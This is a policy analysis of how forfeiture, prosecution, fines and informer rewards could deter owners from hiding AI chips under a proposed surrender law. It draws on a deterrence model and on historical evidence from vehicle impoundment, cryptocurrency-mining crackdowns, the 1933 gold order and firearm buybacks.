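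The $20 million case may be more realistic than it looks, because a surrender law would make unmonitored computing scarce and a company that wants to do forbidden research could not buy it legally. Forfeiture would deter such an owner more than prosecution, since losing the chips is worse than a 30 percent chance of the sentence. But agents would still have to find nine out of ten clusters. The penalty would have to grow with what the owner hopes to gain, which is hard to arrange because nobody can observe that value.

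Fines also deter less when owners cannot pay them, which the economist Steven Shavell has called the judgment-proof problem. In this example, a $4 million fine deters better than a prosecution only if the government can expect to collect more than $3 million of it. A start-up whose main asset is its chips may be unable to pay a fine once the government has taken them. If the government collects none of the fine, the threshold goes back up to 33 percent.

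Leasing weakens forfeiture too. Suppose the start-up rents the 64 chips for a total of $1.8 million and would stop paying if agents took them. Hiding the chips is worth $1.2 million, and surrendering them is worth $200,000. The gain from hiding is still $1 million, but the start-up has much less to lose, so the threshold for forfeiture alone rises to 83 percent. If the lease required the start-up to keep paying rent after a forfeiture, as the yacht company's lease did, the threshold would return to 33 percent, as long as the start-up had the money to pay.

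A company also needs people to install and run hidden chips, and those people weigh their own gains and risks. Suppose an engineer would get a $50,000 bonus for keeping a secret cluster running and would pay $2 million to avoid the likely prison sentence. With q at 30 percent, the engineer should refuse if the chance of discovery is above about 8 percent. Forfeiture of the company's chips would hardly affect this decision. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky made a related argument in 1993 for punishing employees as well as their firms, since a firm can dismiss an employee but cannot imprison one.

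Neither forfeiture nor prosecution would do much to deter a foreign government that wanted a secret cluster in the United States, which makes state backing the hardest case. The government could reimburse the fine, replace the money spent on chips and bring its staff home before trial.

### How likely is discovery?

No law requires owners to surrender AI chips, so there is no record of how often agents find chips hidden to avoid surrender. The available evidence covers who owns chips, which data centers outsiders can see, and how many chips smugglers have moved.

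The owners of most frontier AI chips are known. *How to Catch a GPU* uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that owned them, and counted another 1.12 million in its total for China. The remaining 3.4 million or so had smaller or unknown owners. That number is lower if the paper used data from before April 2026, when Epoch corrected an error that had inflated its category for other owners by about a million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* guesses that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 15,000 clusters the size of the start-up's.

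Epoch traced 78 percent of the chips to their owners, but that figure is not a sound estimate of p because the identified owners are mostly large companies, which have the least chance of hiding anything. Identifying a chip's owner also does not reveal its location. Epoch had identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

Still, ownership records would help a lot under a surrender law. If a seller's records show that a start-up bought 64 chips and the register lists none, agents can ask the start-up where the chips are. For chips bought openly from a distributor, p is probably well above every threshold in the original example. It is most uncertain for chips that have passed through several resellers or a shell company.

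Looking for the buildings that house chips helps only with very large clusters. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, uses the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, and draws about 100 kilowatts, much like millions of ordinary businesses.

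The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but they would have to detect clusters several hundred times smaller to find those near the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Owners who disguise their facilities would make detection even harder.

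Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how often violations are noticed. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the upper bound.

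However, the government can detect smuggling without finding the hardware. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not show where the chips are. In the four large smuggling cases, the government seems to have recovered only about 5 percent of the hardware by value.

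Forfeiture requires agents to reach the chips, while prosecution requires them to identify a suspect. The model uses the same probability of discovery, p, for both, so it overstates the deterrent effect of prosecution when owners hide behind shell companies and that of forfeiture when chips move quickly.

Selling hidden chips is riskier than using them, because sellers' advertisements give undercover buyers somewhere to start, while a start-up that trains models in a rented data-center cage does not advertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' own stock figures, which CNAS considered unreliable, implied about 100,000 H100s.

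The chance of discovery also builds up over time. If agents had a 10 percent chance of finding a cluster each year, they would have a 27 percent chance of finding it within three years and a 34 percent chance within four. But by then the chips would have lost much of their value, so late discovery adds more to the threat of prosecution than to the threat of forfeiture.

For a small cluster bought through intermediaries, a total chance of 5 to 30 percent seems defensible, though this wide range is a guess. It suggests that forfeiture alone would usually fail to deter such an owner, but that forfeiture combined with a prosecution or a collectible fine might work. Better detection could change this result.

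### Paying people who know where the chips are

Paying informers is probably the cheapest way to raise the chance of detecting small clusters. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs likely to be effective and note strong precedents for them. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to *Issue Brief*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Outsiders can help too. A research firm took a chip apart and discovered that TSMC had made chips for Huawei, which export officials apparently did not know.

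Suppose six people besides the founder know about the cage, including two engineers, a bookkeeper and a technician at the data center. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the government, the chance that at least one does is 26 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the combined chance rises to 47 percent. In the original example, this raises p from below the threshold for forfeiture alone to well above it. Rewards are less useful against a founder who runs 17 chips alone in a garage.

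The risk of being reported could encourage owners to come forward, because the draft clause protects chips that are declared late but before an inspection. A founder who suspects that an engineer is about to call the Commerce Department has a good reason to declare the chips first.

American law already offers some rewards for tips about goods, but the terms are poor. Under 19 U.S.C. § 1619, *Award of compensation to informers*, the government may pay an informer up to 25 percent of what it recovers from a customs violation. If it destroys the goods or keeps them for official use, it may pay up to 25 percent of their appraised value. An informer can receive at most $250,000 per case, a cap Congress has not raised since 1984. For $2 million of chips, the cap cuts the maximum reward from $500,000 to $250,000.

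Section 401(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code applies this scheme to export seizures, but an informer can be paid only if Congress has appropriated the money. Neither provision would cover a surrender duty outside the customs and export laws.

Payment is also discretionary and can be slow. Three people whose information led to the seizure of a Lear jet claimed awards in December 1974 and January 1975, according to the Court of Claims. The government refused, they sued, and in July 1977 they settled for a total of $50,000, then the maximum for a case. A fourth man, who said he had revealed the jet's location, was suing for his own award in 1978.

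Congress may soon create a better program for export violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that the Commerce Department collects because of their information. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April 2026 (WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The Senate passed the act on May 20, and it reached the House the next day. CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists no later action. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed three chip bills that sponsors expected to add to the annual defense bill, and this act was not among them. If it does not pass by early January, it will lapse with this Congress.

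The bill would do little for someone who reports a hidden cluster. The program's stated purpose, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026), includes rewarding information that leads to forfeiture under ECRA. But the awards section covers only fines and bases awards on the amount collected. If the start-up forfeited its 64 chips but paid no fine, the informer would get nothing. The bill also covers only violations of export-control law, so a separate surrender law would have to create its own reward program.

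IAPS acknowledges that people have little reason to report a small foreign reseller that cannot pay a fine. A reward based on the value of the forfeited chips would avoid this problem, because the chips are worth something even if their owner is bankrupt.

The bill's rules on insiders would also need changing. A company's compliance staff and internal auditors generally cannot claim an award unless they first report the problem internally and wait 120 days. In that time, 64 H100s could do about two-thirds of the computing needed to reach the upper training limit, or the founder could move the chips. Another rule excludes anyone who got the information by breaking criminal law, which might exclude an engineer who helped install the secret cluster and knows the most about it.

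The reward should not give people a reason to stage violations. IAPS thinks this is unlikely under the Senate bill, because the money comes only from penalties on the wrongdoer. A schemer who owned the 64 chips would also lose by staging their discovery, giving up $2 million to earn at most $500,000. But someone could lease chips, hide them and have a friend report them, leaving the leasing company to fight for its property. The following subsection is meant to prevent this:

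> (q) *Rewards.* If a person's original information leads the government to undeclared chips in a covered cluster, the government shall pay that person between 10 and 25 percent of the chips' value on the day agents secured them, up to $10 million. The government shall pay the reward whether or not a court orders forfeiture, and shall pay at least half of it within 90 days of securing the chips. A person who planned the concealment, or who acts for someone who did, receives nothing. The money comes from a permanent appropriation.

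The engineer who followed orders could still collect payment, but without a separate appropriation there might be no money for it, because subsection (i) gives innocent lenders first claim on the proceeds after costs.

### Removing chips without deterring anyone

Even if the threat of forfeiture persuaded no owner to surrender chips, forfeiture would end the secret use of the chips that agents found. Suppose 100 start-ups have each hidden 64 chips, and agents have a 10 percent chance of finding each cluster. This is below all four thresholds in the original example, so nobody surrenders. With forfeiture, the government takes ten clusters, or 640 chips. With prosecution alone and a 30 percent conviction rate, it takes three clusters, or 192 chips. Agents could hold the other seven temporarily as evidence, but the chips would normally go back to their owners after an acquittal.

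If the chance of discovery is instead 20 percent, forfeiture alone still deters none of these owners and removes 1,280 chips. Forfeiture combined with prosecution makes surrender the better choice for all 100 and brings in 6,400 chips, most of which agents would never have found. Real owners differ, so the change would be more gradual. But deterrence can bring in chips that searches would miss, so a law designed only to seize hardware would leave most of a hidden stock in place.

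A court order to move the chips is the clearest example of removal without deterrence. It puts found chips under observation as reliably as forfeiture does, but the owner still has chips in a monitored facility, as they would after an honest declaration. The order alone therefore gives the owner no reason not to try hiding them first. In the original example, combining such orders with prosecution produces a threshold of 25 percent, compared with 17 percent for prosecution with forfeiture. Moving the chips without taking title makes sense when a lab has forgotten four broken ones in a cupboard, but using it as the normal response to deliberate concealment would encourage more concealment.

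Seizing AI chips should also have a more lasting effect than seizing most smuggled goods, if the rest of the agreement works. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that once every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility, governments have to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. An owner who loses 64 hidden chips would have difficulty buying replacements outside the system. Each successful case would therefore permanently reduce the hidden stock, though it would not erase any models already trained on the chips.

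Owners should not be able to keep their chips by hiding them for long enough. Under customs law, section 1621 of title 19 generally gives the government five years from discovering an offense to sue, or two years from discovering that the property was involved, whichever is later. Time when the property is hidden does not count toward the five years. A surrender law should copy this rule, even though chips that surface after six years may be worth little except to a buyer who cannot get legal ones.

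Deterring violations can conflict with removing the chips. Prosecutors may want to leave a cluster running while they identify the founder and collect evidence of intent, which makes a conviction more likely. But the cluster can continue forbidden training while they wait. Agents should therefore usually secure the chips at once and build the criminal case from the inventory, the sales records and the people who worked there. Waiting is easier to justify if the cluster is switched off, or if watching it is likely to lead investigators to a larger one.

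## What earlier seizures and compulsory surrenders achieved

The calculations for the start-up's 64 chips assume that owners weigh the risk of losing their hardware before deciding to hide it. Nobody has tested this for AI chips, but governments have taken cars from unlicensed drivers, computers from illegal cryptocurrency miners, gold from savers and rifles from licensed owners. The most careful studies, which are of cars, suggest that losing property changes the owner's behavior much more than the threat of seizure changes other people's.

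### Cars driven without a valid license

Suspending a driver's license doesn't take away the car, and as many as 75 percent of suspended drivers keep driving. California therefore began taking cars as well in January 1995. One law let police impound a car for 30 days if its driver had a suspended license or had never had one. Another allowed forfeiture if the driver owned the car and had a previous conviction for the same offense.

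DeYoung (1997), in *An Evaluation of the Specific Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment*, studied 12,724 drivers in four California cities. One group had lost their cars to impoundment in 1995. Courts had convicted the other group of the same offenses in 1994, before the new laws took effect. Over the following year, the drivers who had lost their cars did better on every measure:

| Difference from drivers who kept their cars | First offenders | Repeat offenders |
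|---|---|---|
| Convictions for driving without a valid license | 23.8% fewer | 34.2% fewer |
| All traffic convictions | 18.1% fewer | 22.3% fewer |
| Crashes | 24.7% fewer | 37.6% fewer |

Everyone in the comparison group had been convicted, so the study comes close to comparing punishing the person alone with punishing the person and also taking the car. Its results support doing both, but they cannot show what seizure would achieve without prosecution.

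The true effect is probably smaller than these numbers. DeYoung adjusted for differences between the groups but could not assign drivers to them at random, and the groups came from different years. Crash rates among suspended drivers fell steeply throughout the mid-1990s, so the 1995 group would probably have had fewer crashes anyway. Part of the benefit also came simply from drivers having less opportunity to reoffend during the month they had no car.

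Despite the second law, California's police hardly ever used forfeiture. The best evidence on forfeiture comes from Portland, Oregon, where the city could seize a car and then sue for title. A 1995 evaluation that DeYoung describes found that drivers who lost their cars reoffended about half as often as similar drivers who did not. But forfeiting the car reduced reoffending no more than holding it briefly and returning it.

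If that were true of chips, the government could skip the lawsuit, move the 64 chips to a monitored facility and leave the owner with title. It may not be, because losing title often added little to the penalty in Portland. The State of Oregon's *DWI and Vehicle Action Programs*, which summarizes six evaluations, reports that many of these offenders drive "junkers" worth little more than the cost of storing them. Losing title to $2 million of chips would be a much larger penalty.

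According to the summary, an owner who lent a car without knowing the driver was suspended can usually get it back by signing an agreement to forfeit it if the same driver uses it again. These agreements appear to keep the cars away from offenders. A court could return the start-up's chips to the leasing company on similar terms, so that the company would forfeit them if it leased them to another customer who hid them.

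### Whether the threat deterred other drivers

A surrender law has to influence owners whom agents have never caught. In *An Evaluation of the General Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment*, DeYoung (1998) looked for this kind of effect in the crash records of all suspended drivers in California, about a million people at any one time. He divided five years into 65 four-week periods and checked whether crashes fell when the impoundment laws took effect.

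Crashes among the drivers the laws targeted fell by 13.6 percent, but crashes among ordinary licensed drivers, whom the laws did not threaten, fell by 8.3 percent at the same time. Once DeYoung accounted for this, little of the effect remained, and it soon faded. Crashes are an indirect measure, and the laws might have kept some careful drivers at home without changing the crash rate much. Still, the threat of losing a car clearly had a much smaller effect than losing one did.

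Canadian studies show the same pattern. In 2010, Ontario began impounding cars for seven days when a driver was over the alcohol limit or refused a test. The US highway safety agency, NHTSA, cites a study that associated the program with 29 percent fewer repeat offenses in the three months after drivers got their licenses back. Two later studies found no reduction in alcohol-related crashes or deaths among drivers in general. NHTSA also notes that 29 US states allow forfeiture for drunk driving or driving with a suspended license, but that there is little information on how they use it or whether it works.

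DeYoung thought the main weakness of license suspension was that the offense is almost invisible, since a police officer cannot tell from the street whether a driver has a license. Taking the car increases the penalty but not the chance of detection, and the same problem arises with a hidden cluster of AI chips.

### Minnesota's license plates and the value of speed

Under a 1988 Minnesota law, anyone arrested for drunk driving a third time lost the license plates of every car they owned, a cheaper measure than taking the cars. Judges issued the orders at first, and *Effect of Minnesota's License Plate Impoundment Law on Recidivism* (Rodgers, 1994) found no evidence that their orders reduced reoffending. From 1991, the arresting officer issued the order on the spot, and drivers who received one then reoffended significantly less than those who did not.

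The change made the penalty faster, but also more common, because the courts had often failed to apply the law. The study cannot separate the effects of speed and frequency. Either way, the result favors a chip law that lets agents secure hardware on the day they find it. A court can decide who owns the chips afterward, as the draft clause provides.

In 1998, Minnesota extended license plate impoundment to first offenders with a blood alcohol level of 0.20 or more. Drivers just above that line are much like drivers just below it, and *Evaluation of Minnesota's Vehicle Plate Impoundment Law for Impaired Drivers* (Leaf and Preusser, 2011) compared the two groups. Among those arrested from 2001 to 2003, 6.8 percent of drivers below the line had another drunk-driving offense within a year, compared with 5.0 percent of drivers above it who had a record of losing their plates.

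That gap probably overstates the policy's effect, because only about half of the drivers above the line had such a record, and officers may have been more thorough with some kinds of driver than others. Among all drivers above the line, with or without a record, the rate was about 5.7 percent, roughly a sixth lower than among drivers below it. The same calculation for 1998 to 2000 gives almost the same result. The effect is modest, but this is some of the most credible evidence on vehicle penalties, and it comes from a penalty that let owners keep their cars.

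### Crackdowns on hidden mining computers

Cryptocurrency miners run specialized computers around the clock to earn bitcoin and similar currencies. The machines are noisy, run hot and use a lot of electricity, so a secret mining site resembles a hidden AI cluster more closely than a car does. But the governments that search for these sites mostly want to protect their power grids, and they look for stolen or subsidized electricity.

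Iran has probably searched hardest for unlicensed cryptocurrency mining machines. Fortune (2021) reported that 85 percent of mining there was unlicensed and that the government was using spies to find machines hidden in homes, mosques and other places. By early 2025, the state power company had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) relayed an estimate that three times as many were still running. Later that year, an electricity official in Tehran put the number lower, at 427,000, with more than 95 percent of them unlicensed (ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran*).

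Taken at face value, these numbers suggest Iran had found between a quarter and just over a third of the machines. In the original example, forfeiture alone would deter the start-up if the chance of discovery were above 33 percent. Iranian miners seem to have faced a risk not far below that, yet they kept mining. One likely reason is that complying offered them little, since licensed miners pay much more for electricity. The model produces the same result when surrender pays nothing.

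The crackdown also shows that officials can find small sites. The Iranian news agency WANA reported that searches in Tehran Province had uncovered 104 illegal farms with 1,465 machines, which drew about 3,359 kilowatts. The average farm had 14 machines and drew 32 kilowatts, less than the roughly 45 kilowatts the start-up's 64 chips would use.

*İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reported in August that Iranian police had taken another 7,556 machines in four months of 2026. Two months earlier, the authorities were offering rewards for tips, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). On December 2, 2026, Iran's parliament approved part of a bill that would add penalties for the miners themselves. Offenders would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they had used, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's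 *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Repeat offenders could go to prison. The added penalties suggest that legislators did not think taking the machines was enough.

Malaysia has also relied mainly on seizing machines. It has no specific law on cryptocurrency mining, so the usual offense is tampering with an electricity meter. Between 2022 and May 2026, officials carried out 3,049 raids and seized 75,578 machines but arrested only 629 people, or about one for every five raids, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The police have crushed some machines with a steamroller in front of reporters.

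The national power company had better information than the police. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the company identified 13,827 premises that had stolen electricity for mining since 2020, and that it now uses smart meters and a database of suspects. Yet the problem has persisted. *Malaysia Faces Escalating RM4.57B Power-Theft Crisis Tied to Illegal Crypto Mining* (Le, 2025) reports that power-theft cases rose from 610 in 2018 to about 2,397 in 2024, although better detection may explain part of the increase. In July 2026, police seized 62 machines from two sites in the town of Bandar Seri Iskandar (The Star, *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft*). In November, they seized 48 more in Seri Iskandar (Astro Awani, *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*). It is unclear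 whether the same people ran the machines seized in July and November.

China went further and banned mining altogether in 2021. The University of Cambridge estimated that China had hosted 69 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in early 2020. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reported that the country's measured share fell to almost nothing in the summer of 2021 but was back at 21 percent by December. Some miners had probably never stopped. These estimates depend partly on internet addresses, which miners can disguise.

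By the end of 2025, China had about 14 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity, the third-largest share, according to Bitcoin News. That share is weak evidence that the ban partly succeeded, because the network has grown so much. Its capacity had passed 1,100 exahashes per second (an exahash is a quintillion guesses at the number that earns a reward), of which China had about 155. The entire network was below 200 when the ban began, so China probably has more mining capacity now than it did when mining was legal. Newer machines are much faster, however, so the number of machines in China may well have fallen.

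Many of the miners who left China went to Kazakhstan or the United States. A duty to surrender chips in one country would likewise push some owners to ship them abroad, which is one reason the draft agreement binds many governments.

Russia legalized cryptocurrency mining in November 2024 on condition that businesses joined a government register, and it has since banned mining in several regions that are short of power. In June 2025, a deputy finance minister said that only about 30 percent of miners had registered. Registration exposed miners to taxes and offered them little in return. Russia was still the world's second-largest mining country at the end of 2025, with 15.5 percent of capacity.

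### The gold order of 1933

The United States has once before ordered private owners to hand over a valuable, ordinary possession. On April 5, 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt gave people until May 1 to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to a bank. The bank paid for them in other money at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Each person could keep $100 in gold, along with rare coins and gold for use in industry or art. A willful violation could bring a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

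The Gold Reserve Act of January 1934 added legal action against the gold itself. The government could have any unlawfully withheld gold forfeited under the procedure for illegal imports, and the owner also owed a penalty of twice its value. Under the same rule, the start-up would lose $2 million worth of chips and owe a $4 million penalty, the same amount as the civil fine in the earlier deterrence model.

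*A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, reports that about $570 million of gold coin was outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve at the end of February 1933. In January 1934, $287 million was still missing, so just under half had been surrendered. The true compliance rate was higher, because some of the missing coins had been lost, melted or taken abroad years before.

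People returned much of the gold in March 1933, before the order existed, so the penalties cannot explain those returns. The Federal Reserve had asked banks for the names of customers who had recently withdrawn gold and not brought it back. Savers on these lists had good reason to expect a visit. Others had coins that no bank could trace to them, and they probably account for most of the gold that stayed hidden. The double penalty came too late to explain any of the 1933 returns, so these figures cannot show whether it worked.

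One early prosecution shows why a government might want the power to take the object as well as prosecute its owner. Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had more than 5,000 ounces of gold at Chase National Bank. He sued when the bank refused to give it to him, and prosecutors promptly indicted him for not surrendering it. The prosecution failed because the president had signed the surrender order, which the law required the Treasury secretary to sign. The government issued a corrected order, and Campbell lost the gold anyway.

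Holding out could be profitable. At the end of January 1934, Roosevelt raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce, so people who had obeyed and surrendered theirs missed a 69 percent increase. Owners of AI chips could also profit by defying a surrender law if unmonitored computing became scarce. They would be more willing to come forward early if the government promised to pay them any later increase in compensation.

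### Registering and surrendering guns

Gun laws separate the duty to register a weapon, which the owner can then keep, from the duty to surrender it. A chip law would combine the two duties. Only some governments pay for surrendered weapons.

After the Sandy Hook school shooting, Connecticut required owners of certain semi-automatic rifles to register them by January 1, 2014. Owners could keep their rifles but received no payment, and failure to register was a felony. Owners registered about 50,000 rifles. Newspapers reported estimates of between 50,000 and 350,000 unregistered rifles, with the higher figures coming from people in the gun industry. On those estimates, between 13 and 50 percent of the rifles were registered. The state had no list of existing rifles to check registrations against, and it did not prosecute large numbers of owners.

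New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019 and bought them from their owners. Payments ranged from 25 to 95 percent of a base price, depending on condition. When the buyback ended in December, the police had collected or arranged to modify about 61,000 banned firearms. The auditor-general praised how the police ran the scheme but could not say how well it had worked, because estimates of the number of banned firearms ranged from 55,000 to 240,000.

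| Program | What the owner received | Handed in or registered | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gold coin, 1933 | The official price | About $283 million | About $570 million |
| Connecticut rifles, 2013 | Nothing, but kept the rifle | About 50,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 |
| New Zealand firearms, 2019 | 25 to 95 percent of a base price | About 61,000 | 55,000 to 240,000 |

The two paid programs seem to have done better than the unpaid one, but the estimated totals are too uncertain to prove it. The public mood also differed. New Zealanders were responding to a national tragedy, and their Parliament had passed its law almost unanimously, while many gun owners in Connecticut thought their law was unconstitutional.

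Canada's experience with firearms shows that offering payment is not enough to make owners surrender their property. In 2020, the government banned about 1,500 models of firearm and promised to compensate owners, then extended the amnesty for existing owners several times while it worked out how to collect the guns. By 2025, businesses, whose stock was easy to identify, had surrendered more than 12,000 firearms. When the government tested the program for individuals in Cape Breton that autumn, it expected about 200 firearms and got 25. The trial was small and brief, but owners had already seen several deadlines pass without consequences, and many hoped that a later government would drop the program.

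The draft agreement's 120-day deadline would be credible only if the monitored facilities were ready by then. If Congress had to postpone the deadline, owners might reasonably expect the next one to be postponed too.

### Forfeiture and crime in general

Economists have also studied whether forfeiture reduces crime across whole cities and states. This research is mostly about drug cases, and usually about whether police should keep the money.

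The strongest result in favor of forfeiture comes from Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, who studied a 1984 federal law that let local police keep up to 80 percent of the proceeds from joint cases with federal agencies. In states where police had been allowed to keep much less, crime fell by about 17 percent after the law passed, relative to places where the law made little difference to what police could keep. Drug arrests rose by about 37 percent. Traffic deaths also rose, apparently because officers had less time for traffic enforcement.

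The police had more money and a new reason to pursue certain offenses. Either could have reduced crime, so the reduction doesn't show that criminals feared losing their property. Under the draft chip clause, the proceeds would go to the Treasury, so neither effect would occur unless Congress funded enforcement separately.

In later work for the Institute for Justice, the economist Brian Kelly combined a decade of federal payments to local police with data on crime and drug use, and found no such benefit. More forfeiture money did not help police solve more crimes or reduce drug use. Seizures did respond to local budgets, increasing by about 9 percent when unemployment rose by one percentage point. The institute campaigns against civil forfeiture, but its finding about money agrees with academic research. In 2007, Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found that police made more drug arrests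 when they could keep more of what they seized, and that county governments responded by cutting police budgets. In 2011, Jefferson Holcomb and colleagues found that police in states with strict forfeiture laws made more use of the federal program, which let them avoid those laws.

New Mexico provides the most direct test of abolition. In July 2015, it ended civil forfeiture under state law, required a conviction and sent all proceeds to the state's general fund. The Institute for Justice compared New Mexico's crime rates with those of Colorado and Texas and found no increase after the reform. Albuquerque, the state's largest city, weakened the test by continuing to seize cars under its own ordinance until 2018. Forfeiture is also a small part of policing, so other influences on a state's crime rate could easily hide its effect.

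Neither side's findings can settle whether forfeiting hidden chips would deter anyone, because a start-up can't secretly train a model without chips, whereas a drug dealer can keep selling drugs after losing a car. The evidence on police incentives applies better to chips, and it supports keeping the proceeds away from the agency that seizes them.

### Certainty and severity

Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concludes that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more reliably than the length of the sentence. It finds good evidence that a higher risk of arrest deters people, but much less evidence that a higher risk of prison after arrest does. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found in 2017 that crime responds consistently to the number of police and less clearly to tougher sentences.

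The size of the penalty for hiding chips may still matter. Most research on severity examines what happens when an already long prison term gets longer. It offers little evidence on whether an owner would behave differently if the penalty rose from a $5,000 fine to the loss of $2 million of hardware. The research suggests that, once the law provides for forfeiture and prosecution is a credible threat, spending another million dollars on investigators would probably achieve more than adding five years to the maximum sentence.

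A register can make offenders more likely to be caught. After a 2005 reform, Danish police recorded the DNA of a much larger share of the people charged with crimes. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø found that being added to the database reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42 percent. The penalties had not changed, but the police could now match a person to a crime scene. A chip register would similarly let agents match a serial number to a buyer.

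Tax research supports the same conclusion, and tax reporting is closer to a declaration duty. In another Danish study, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, the tax authority audited thousands of randomly chosen people. Evasion was close to zero for income that an employer or bank had already reported to the government, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. If the government can get serial numbers and buyers' names from Nvidia and its distributors, an owner's declaration will mostly confirm what officials already know. A surrender law that depends on owners alone to report their chips would be more like the Connecticut rifle register.

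Fast, certain penalties do not always work. Hawaii's HOPE program gave people on probation a short, almost automatic jail stay each time they broke a rule. In a randomized trial, participants were 55 percent less likely to be arrested for a new crime, but when researchers repeated the trial in four other places, they found no overall benefit. Both trials involved people with drug problems or long criminal records, who may respond to incentives differently from a company with lawyers.

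### How far the comparisons apply to AI chips

In the vehicle studies, drivers who lost a car offended less, yet mining went on after Iran and Malaysia had seized more than 300,000 machines between them. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the vehicle studies followed individual drivers, while the mining figures count all the machines in a country. Some Iranian miners may have quit after a raid and been replaced by others. No study seems to have followed the people raided to see how many started again.

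Miners in Iran can replace seized machines, and drivers can buy another old car after surrendering one. Hidden chips would be harder to replace if every new chip went to a monitored facility. Without that control, owners could replace the chips they lost under a surrender law.

Forfeiture should also matter more to an owner of AI chips than to a miner, because the chips are worth far more relative to the electricity they use. The stolen electricity at the Malaysian premises was worth about $80,000 per site, while the 25 machines found in a typical raid would cost $37,500 to replace, assuming $1,500 each. The start-up's 64 chips would use about $40,000 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, but the hardware costs $2 million. This difference is also a reason not to rely too much on the Portland finding that permanently taking a cheap car achieved no more than holding it temporarily.

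The chips' high price can also make forfeiture harder to enforce. Few people would risk prison to keep an old car, but an owner with millions of dollars at stake can afford shell companies, false labels and good lawyers. Almost all the drivers in these studies were individuals whom the police could identify at the roadside, so the evidence is weakest for well-organized owners, who worry the drafters most.

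Chips are clearly easier to trace than gold or rifles. Gold coins have no serial numbers, and Connecticut had no complete list of rifle owners. Sellers' records would provide much of such a list for chips, but not for those that have passed through several resellers or had their serial numbers altered.

Waiting is also more expensive for an owner of chips than for an owner of gold. Gold hidden in 1933 was worth more the next year and is worth far more today. A chip left unused for five years loses most of its market value, so the owner has to run it to profit from hiding it. Running it creates evidence, because engineers have to maintain it, customers or researchers have to use it, and somebody has to pay for the power.

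Electricity use will probably expose fewer AI clusters than it did mining sites. The farms around Tehran were no larger than the start-up's cage, but Iranian officials could look for heavy use in houses and mosques, or for customers on the wrong tariff. Malaysian miners were exposed because they stole electricity. The start-up pays its bills and rents space in a commercial data center, where 45 kilowatts is unremarkable. If it moved the chips to a house to avoid the data center's records, a smart meter would be much more likely to reveal them.

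## Setting graduated civil and criminal penalties

Congress would also have to decide how heavily to punish each violation. A single severe penalty for every undeclared cluster would be simple, but courts would have to treat a lab that filed ten days late like a company that hid 10,000 chips to train a forbidden model. It would also give someone who had already hidden a few chips no reason not to hide more.

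### Why each extra chip should cost more

Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offense so that offenders have a reason to choose a lesser one. The economist George Stigler called this effect marginal deterrence in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). His example was a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000.

In the earlier deterrence example, hiding a chip instead of surrendering it gains the owner about $15,600. Suppose agents have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, and would then seize every chip in it and collect a flat fine of $4 million. Each extra hidden chip would add about $9,400 to the owner's expected loss from seizure, which is less than the gain, and nothing to the fine. Hiding therefore becomes more attractive as the cluster grows, and the flat fine would deter only owners with fewer than 128 chips. A fine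 of $62,500 per chip would come to the same $4 million for 64 chips and would deter owners regardless of how many chips they had.

Forfeiture grows with the number of chips automatically. A prison sentence does not, unless sentencing rules make it longer for larger clusters.

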